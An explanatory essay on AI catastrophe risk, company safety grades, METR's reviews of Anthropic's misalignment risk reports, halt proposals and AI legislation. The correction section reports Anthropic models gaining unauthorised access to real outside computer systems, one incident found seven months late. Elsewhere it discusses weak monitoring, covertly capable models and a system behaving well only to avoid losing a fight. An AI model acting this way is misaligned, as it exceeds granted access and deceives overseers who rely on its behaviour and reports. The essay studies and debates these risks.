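The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, has experts grade the leading AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D, and Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The top scorers did much better in other areas. Anthropic, for example, got a B+ for sharing information and a C+ overall.

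The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, four of them about existential safety. Seven outside experts chose how to weight the indicators and graded each company against an absolute standard. The institute then averaged their grades. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), most of the evidence was public, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey.

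The panel credited the companies with some constructive attempts but called them "entirely inadequate". Reviewers doubted that reading a model's reasoning or looking inside it would be enough, because "detection is not prevention". They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause on their own if they came close to their red lines.

These grades are informed opinions about how well the companies have prepared, and a D+ doesn't translate into a probability of catastrophe. The panel includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have both warned of the danger for years, and other experts might have graded less harshly. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the seven panelists disagreed. A company can also get an F partly because it has published nothing. That is harsh if the company has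 a good unpublished plan, but outsiders have no way to test it.

### A right conclusion from a weak argument

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, as of mid-July, as "low". METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed the report's argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

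Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. Some examples that the company left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

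Anthropic's claims can be divided in roughly the same way. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly. Another is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, without anyone knowing, is very unlikely. A third is that, if a model did have this flaw, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A simple version of the calculation is

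P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(capable enough | misaligned) × P(safeguards fail | both).

Suppose the company puts these at 1%, 1% and 30%. The risk is then 0.003%. A reviewer who finds the evidence about alignment and safeguards unconvincing might put them at 20%, 1% and 80%, which makes the risk 0.16%, over fifty times higher. The company and the reviewer might still both call the risk low. The reviewer can reject most of the argument and accept the conclusion, because the second probability is small enough by itself to keep the risk low.

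An even clearer case came in the spring, when METR (2026) reviewed a different section of Anthropic's February report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a small survey of its own staff with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a major field.

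METR agreed that the risk was low, so pessimists can't treat such a review as evidence that it is high. But METR's agreement didn't depend on alignment training working, so the review doesn't support optimists' claim that it does.

An argument that relies on a model's limited ability also weakens as models become more capable. If the next model has a 60% chance of being capable enough instead of 1%, the reviewer's estimate rises from 0.16% to 9.6%, even if alignment and safeguards are as good as before. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk from the models of summer 2025 very low but not fully negligible. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's rating for misalignment risk was still "very low" in February 2026 and rose to "low" in August.

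Showing that a model is too weak is also getting harder. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities without writing harder tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on trends and on what Anthropic had told it.

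By November, METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it still thought the risk of catastrophe from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's accompanying study (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). At twice the speed, an argument that models are safe because their abilities are limited would hold for one year if it would otherwise have held for two.

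Outsiders depend on the company for much of this evidence. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and gave up its veto over what they publish. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too socially close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants. The criticism is fair with respect to authority, but a reviewer under Anthropic's control would probably not have called the August report far from adequate. METR's work is therefore useful evidence, even if METR can't stop anything.

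### An international halt

By Kraus's description, Yudkowsky and Soares instead want a treaty to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Such a treaty would be one way to reach the cultural plateau, one of the four survival stories. Its proponents have to answer the same questions about it as the companies do about their plans.

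In November 2025, researchers at their institute published a much more detailed draft agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computer operations. That limit is less than a tenth of the usual outside estimates for GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the ban would stop much more than superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips, and anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that makes dangerous AI easier to build.

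This plan is more specific than the companies' plans about who does what. Some of it also resembles what governments have done before, such as sending inspectors to count nuclear material, and large data centres are hard to hide. A ban on research is much harder to check, because a few people with a good idea can work without a data centre.

That weakness matters more over time. If better methods let developers get the same result with a third of the computing power each year, then after five years a training run at the legal limit would match one that takes 243 times the limit today. A limit on computing power therefore also loses its effect eventually, unless the ban on research works or governments keep lowering the limit. The draft acknowledges that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

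Demand for something milder has grown. DW11 (2026) reports in *DW11's Shortform* that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". This suggests that some people inside these companies support slowing down, but also that the signatories think the tools are not ready.

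The plan is vaguest about how a halt ends. The draft would keep the restrictions until AI development can go ahead without the dangers, but somebody has to decide when that is. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people can't recognise a correct solution to the alignment problem, governments would have no sound basis for lifting the ban, however long researchers work. Yudkowsky has suggested using the time to make people more intelligent, but that also depends on research, which has not yet demonstrated anything close to the increase needed.

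A halt could still be worth having without an exit plan, because it would give people more time to find one. But it would then postpone the problem, and its supporters would be relying on future research, much as the companies are. A halt would allow more time for that research and make it less likely that someone builds the dangerous system by accident in the meantime. But its supporters first need rival governments to agree, while the companies can start their part at once.

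### Safety by repeated correction

Some optimists think the demand for a complete plan is a mistake. Nobody in 1910 could have explained how millions of people would one day fly safely, but engineers investigated crashes and fixed the causes, and flying became very safe. Kraus similarly argues that AI developers can pause training, check how it is going, try clever tests and make changes, and that they can use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

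This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the lack of a plan means safety is impossible. But early air crashes killed the people on board, and everyone else could learn from the crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI weak enough to test safely is in "a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on earlier methods to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth.

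Kraus objects that they don't explain why there should be such a clean break. If abilities grow gradually, each system will be only a little more dangerous than the one developers have just learned to handle. Google DeepMind also assumes that abilities grow gradually, so showing that this is false would weaken both arguments. The spacecraft comparison also leaves out that engineers could try again after each failure, and that they have landed several craft on Mars despite losing many others.

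Even gradual growth isn't enough if developers are slow to notice failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error in the tests, which an outside partner had built, left them connected. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. The fourth had happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August, when it was putting together transcripts for METR.

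Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and told everyone affected. In one sense, correction worked as optimists expect, since the failures were survivable and outside scrutiny helped uncover one. But the company took seven months to find the January incident, and by then it had built Mythos 5, a more capable model than the one involved.

Correction has to keep up with development. Suppose developers need six months to notice a failure and fix its cause. If a new generation of models arrives every year, they can apply the lesson to the next one, but if one arrives every two months, three more will exist before the fix is ready. METR (2026) favours assessing whole companies at regular intervals instead of checking one model at its public release, which should help find problems in systems that companies use only internally.

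Correction also has to catch every flaw that could be fatal. If there are ten such flaws, each with an independent 95% chance of causing a visible, survivable failure first, the chance that at least one gives no such warning is about 40%. Missing one need not be fatal if other safeguards hold. But a system that behaves well because it predicts it would lose a fight gives no such warning, and more testing of weaker systems may not reveal the flaw.

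Optimists should be able to explain why dangerous failures will show up early and why developers will act on them in time, though they don't need to describe every future fix. Companies could publish how long they take to discover and then to fix each serious incident, and whether the problem returns in the next model. If those delays shrink faster than the time between model releases, relying on repeated correction will become easier to defend.

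## Who should have to prove their case when neither side can?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI without proof, much as a judge who can't tell which tenant burned a carpet still has to decide who gets the deposit. Nobody has shown that superhuman AI would cause a catastrophe, or that it wouldn't, but companies will go on training more capable systems unless someone stops them. A government that waits for proof is therefore choosing to let them continue.

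What to believe and what to do are separate questions. Someone can want precautions against AI catastrophe while thinking it unlikely, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Someone who thinks catastrophe likely can still reject a particular precaution because it wouldn't help.

### What is a precaution worth?

A simple rule connects the two questions. A precaution is worth taking if

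C < Δp × L,

where C is its cost, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and Δp is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Suppose the risk is 1% and a measure would remove a fifth of it, leaving 0.8%. The measure is worth up to 0.2% of L. If the risk is only 0.1%, removing a fifth of it is worth up to 0.02% of L. If L is the death of all 8 billion people, those figures come to 16 million and 1.6 million lives.

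This rule doesn't require proof, but it does require a probability, and people who decline to give one still act as if they had. Suppose a measure costs 0.01% of L and would remove a fifth of the risk. A government that rejects it is acting as if the risk were below 0.05%. Calculating this threshold can also settle an argument early. Hinton, who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, and a sceptic who puts it at 1% should both support this measure, because both estimates are far above 0.05%.

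A claim about how much a measure would reduce the risk needs as much support as a claim about how large the risk is. A measure with a one-in-ten chance of working is worth a tenth as much as if it were certain to work. Anyone who proposes a treaty or a licensing system should therefore explain how it would make catastrophe less likely.

Weighing a precaution means counting the benefits that people give up and any new dangers it creates. Suppose a one-year pause would remove a fifth of the risk but delay medical advances that would have saved 5 million lives. If the risk is 1%, the pause saves 16 million lives on average and is worth it, but if the risk is 0.1%, it saves only 1.6 million and is not. If the risk is 1% but the pause also lets less careful developers catch up, adding 0.15 percentage points of risk, the net reduction is only 0.05 points, or 4 million lives, and the pause is no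 longer worth it.

Waiting can be valuable if people learn something in the meantime. Suppose releasing a system brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 2,000 if it isn't, and there is a 1% chance that it isn't. Releasing it now has an average value of about −10. If a year's delay brings a loss of 1 but reveals whether the system is safe, waiting has an average value of almost 9. If the year reveals nothing, the developers have lost 1 and face the same choice as before.

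The rule gives less guidance when L is enormous. If L includes every future generation, almost any precaution passes at almost any probability, and a made-up chance of one in a billion can justify shutting down an industry. The same reasoning can justify developing AI faster, because AI might prevent extinction from another cause.

### Should builders have to show that AI is safe?

People who would put the burden on builders argue that a catastrophe can't be undone and that most of its victims would never have agreed to the risk. A company's own accounts leave out most of the loss. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects to earn $10 billion from a project with a 0.1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion and the project looks profitable, even though the expected loss to everyone is $50 billion.

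Builders also hold most of the evidence. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, Sanders's office pointed out in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover what its agents did in July. The office also quoted earlier promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Companies that make such promises have partly accepted the burden of proof, though some have since weakened their promises.

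Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports Casar's complaint that voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry". That goes too far, since companies sell most products without asking a regulator first, but most of those products can't kill people who never went near them.

This position's difficulty is choosing a standard of proof. If builders have to prove that nothing can go wrong, nobody will meet the burden, and the rule amounts to a ban. Supporters of the position should be able to say what evidence would be enough.

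### Should restrictions need proof of danger?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from past impacts and well-tested physics. They have no comparable record or theory for AI, so their estimates are mostly personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

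They also think that caution already slows AI down where mistakes are dangerous. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that in such fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. This example also supports the other side, because hospitals had adopted the tool before anyone discovered how badly it worked.

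The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar complaint. According to the episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks people worried about AI risk need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state to reduce "a risk that is far from certain". By the rule above, a risk doesn't have to be certain, or even likely, to justify a precaution.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are weak, but an estimate of 0.01% is as unreliable as one of 10%, so the estimates can't justify going without restrictions either. To oppose restrictions because the estimates are unreliable, they need the moral premise that the state has to justify coercion. Many people share that premise, but people who want restrictions can also appeal to freedom, since they didn't consent to the danger. Liberty is also a weaker objection to mild measures, such as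 requiring a company to publish its safety tests, than to prison sentences.

A third view is that neither side should get the benefit of the doubt. Neither can treat its view as the default, and both should be confident only once they have strong arguments. According to Dung, the survival-story paper by Cappelen and colleagues makes this clear, because arguments for survival and for doom both face serious difficulties.

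This seems right as advice about belief, but it can't settle what to do, because the next training run will either go ahead or not while everyone is still unsure. Someone can agree with Dung and support either a pause or unrestricted development, depending on how bad they think each mistake would be.

### When precaution forbids everything

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen. Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a strong version, applied consistently, forbids every option, including inaction. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market to avoid side effects exposes patients to the disease it treats. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

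Sunstein thinks people believe the precautionary principle gives them guidance because they look at only some of the risks. They notice new dangers more than familiar ones, and losses more than benefits they never received. For example, people can identify a patient harmed by a drug, but not one who would have lived if the regulator had approved a drug sooner.

A strong precautionary principle would forbid releasing a superhuman AI, because it might kill everyone. It would also forbid a pause, because a pause might give the lead to a less careful developer or delay a cure. Supporters of a pause can answer that extinction is irreversible and much worse than a delay. Sunstein accepts something like this, having later argued that when nobody can assign probabilities, it can make sense to rule out the option with by far the worst possible outcome, as long as doing so doesn't sacrifice too much.

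To apply that test, people must know what the worst outcomes are. Carpenter and colleagues point out that this is part of the problem with AI, because analysts can't even list all the events they would like to assign probabilities to. Analysts can't list all the dangers of a pause either. So Sunstein's objection shows only that supporters of a pause have to compare it with the alternatives, not that a pause is wrong.

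### Does deep uncertainty favour carrying on?

Cowen (2023) argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical technology. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw that printing would help bring about the scientific revolution and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as fairly unlikely. He distrusts people who argue themselves into fear of AI, because destruction is easier to imagine than the many ways a society might hold together.

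Scott Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander couldn't find a strong version of the argument, so he tested three possible versions on an imagined case in which astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

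Perhaps Cowen meant that things rarely kill humanity, so we should assume AI won't. But we have no record of what alien starships do, and for AI we can choose whichever record suits us. None of about a hundred major inventions has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander counters that a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%, though he doesn't trust either figure.

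Perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is one possibility among a hundred, so its chance is 1%. Then thinking of more things the aliens might want, such as uranium, converts or a home on Venus, would lower the estimated danger from the starship. Or perhaps he meant that the chance is zero until someone proves otherwise. Alexander compares this to doctors saying early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, before anyone had studied the question.

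Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and asked for Cowen's number. He added that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But his own objection to counting scenarios applies here too. As with transformative AI, splitting the probability evenly among outcomes gives a different number depending on how people list them, so total uncertainty doesn't imply any particular number.

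Alexander is right that uncertainty isn't evidence of safety, but he says little about Cowen's argument for acting. Cowen anticipated being asked whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replied that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He argued that if the United States held back, it might give up the benefits and face Chinese AI instead. He saw no prospect of international cooperation, but he supported alignment work and had funded some of it.

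This is a good reason to compare a pause with what would happen without AI progress, rather than with the calm of 1995. It isn't a reason to go as fast as possible, because a government that can't stop a technology may still be able to slow it or require tests. Cowen's agnosticism also weakens his own case for going ahead, because if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, he can't know that it will extend American dominance, as he hopes, or that its benefits will outweigh the disruption.

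Cooperation may also have become a little more plausible. Roll Call reports that members of Congress called for an agreement on AI safety during Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. But that same week, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

A LessWrong reader argued in *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI* that Cowen uses the difficulty of long-term forecasts to dismiss a technical claim about what a machine will do. Engineers in the 1950s couldn't have predicted how nuclear power would change society, but they could tell that a particular reactor design might melt down. The comparison helps only if the technical claim is well supported, as it is for reactors, and people disagree about whether it is for superhuman AI.

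### Protection that doesn't depend on the forecast

Some precautions are worth taking whoever is right about AI. If cleaner indoor air prevents enough ordinary illness to pay for itself, it makes sense even at a 0% risk of catastrophe, and any protection against engineered diseases is a bonus.

This is part of the appeal of resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping AI out of the wrong hands or on aligning every model.

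They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest opponents for assuming that superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake. For example, if clinical trials would delay cures that AI discovers, they want to ask how trials could be faster and still safe.

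They also plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, which would improve the estimate of the probability in the decision rule. In their first tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers that AI agents had written, which shows a limit that may be temporary.

Resilience works best against disasters that leave people able to recover. Backup power and spare hospital beds would help after a cyberattack or a pandemic, but much less against a hostile AI that already controlled factories and power stations. Those who rely on resilience against that danger should have to describe how it would work, as Buterin did with his air filters. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks AI may be so unlike earlier technologies that progress on alignment and governance is urgent. Kapoor and colleagues also want a broad mix of defences that includes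 alignment, so the dispute is partly about which defences should get additional funding.

### Drugs, reactors and toasters

Societies already assign the burden of proof differently for different products. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first show the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe enough for its intended use. Since 1962 the company has also had to provide "substantial evidence", normally from controlled trials, that the drug works. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company can't sell the drug.

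A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty, that the public will have adequate protection. One of the commission's goals is for a reactor to add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident.

The rules for toasters are much looser. A manufacturer can usually start selling one without anyone's permission. If it catches fire and hurts someone, that person has to show that it was probably defective and that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer has a reason to be careful because it might have to pay damages.

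Liability works when the harm is limited, someone survives to sue, and the company can afford the damages. An AI catastrophe would meet none of these conditions, so there is a good case for requiring approval of the most dangerous AI in advance, as with nuclear reactors, instead of relying on lawsuits afterward, as with toasters. But approval requirements also make patients wait longer for useful drugs and prevent some reactors from being built.

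Copying drug approval is also harder than it sounds. Carpenter and colleagues note that doctors know what liver damage looks like and can count how often a drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make this possible. A trial of an AI takeover also could not stop after harming only a few people, as a drug trial can.

Reactors are the closer comparison, because regulators have to judge accidents that have hardly ever happened. They do this partly by estimating how often pumps and valves fail and working out which combinations of failures would be disastrous. AI regulators could count how often agents escape their restrictions, but nobody knows how to turn that rate into a probability of catastrophe. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the US government have insurers price the most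 severe AI risks, as it already does with hypothetical terrorist attacks. The prices would be rough, but people who don't build AI would set them.

### What do the new proposals and laws demand?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 100,000 people eventually signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build superintelligence and sets a very high standard. A drug regulator can approve a drug over the objections of some scientists, but under this standard a large enough group of doubters could keep the ban in place. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether a consensus exists.

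The Sanders and Casar bill is stricter because it bans superintelligence permanently, and no evidence would lift the ban. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used the phrase "match or exceed", which would also have banned AI that was only as capable as people.

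For other advanced AI, the bill works more like drug approval. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a level GPT-4 probably passed by 2023. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then have to get a charter, submit their plans before development, and get approval before public release. Nobody knows yet how hard approval would be to get, because the department would write the rules. During the pause, even excellent evidence of safety wouldn't help a developer, because the end date depends on the government.

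Sanders had used a similar condition in March. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI, and a company could help meet that condition only by lobbying.

The September bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to automate AI research, and a system needs only one to be banned. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this punishes developers for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. Since the sponsors say that today's models can automate research, the article concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built.

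Drug and reactor regulators routinely act before any harm occurs, so Reason's argument about the bill's definition is stronger than the objection to acting early. Any one trait on the list is enough to trigger the ban, so each trait widens it. Because "could lead to" sets no minimum probability, the bill treats a trait that makes superintelligence slightly more likely the same as one that makes it almost certain. A penalty of up to 20 years in prison is severe when the case for it depends on one path that nobody has spelled out.

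Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress. Casar has since proposed a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI.

The state laws require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, a threshold far below AI catastrophe. A developer must follow its own framework but doesn't have to persuade anyone that the framework is good enough.

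New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, requires them to publish safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

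Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal that a company didn't do what it promised, but it can't show that the promises were enough. A reviewer can also accept a company's conclusion while finding its evidence inadequate, as METR did in its review of Anthropic.

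| Proposal or law | Who must show what | Standard | Proof of safety or disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Those who want to build it, that it will be safe and the public wants it | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Proof |
| Sanders and Casar bill, for superintelligence | Nobody can qualify | None | Neither, since the ban is permanent |
| Sanders and Casar bill, for other advanced AI | Developers, that they meet the new department's rules | Not yet written | Proof, in the form of approval before release |
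| California's SB 53 | Large developers, how they manage catastrophic risk | Their own published framework | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, how they manage catastrophic risk | Their own published framework | Disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers, to the public and an independent auditor | An annual audit | Disclosure with an outside check |

In legal terms, the state laws impose something like a burden of production, because developers have to disclose evidence. Requiring approval before release would add a burden of persuasion. Someone who thinks the probabilities are too unreliable to justify a ban can consistently support disclosure, since it would help make them more reliable.

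Disclosure laws would also be worth their cost even if they achieved very little. Suppose the risk of extinction is only 0.001%, and publishing frameworks and incident reports reduces that risk by a thousandth. That saves 80 lives on average. US regulators commonly value a life at more than $10 million, so the laws would be worth over $800 million. But the thousandth is a guess, and reports reduce the risk only if someone with the power to act on them reads them.
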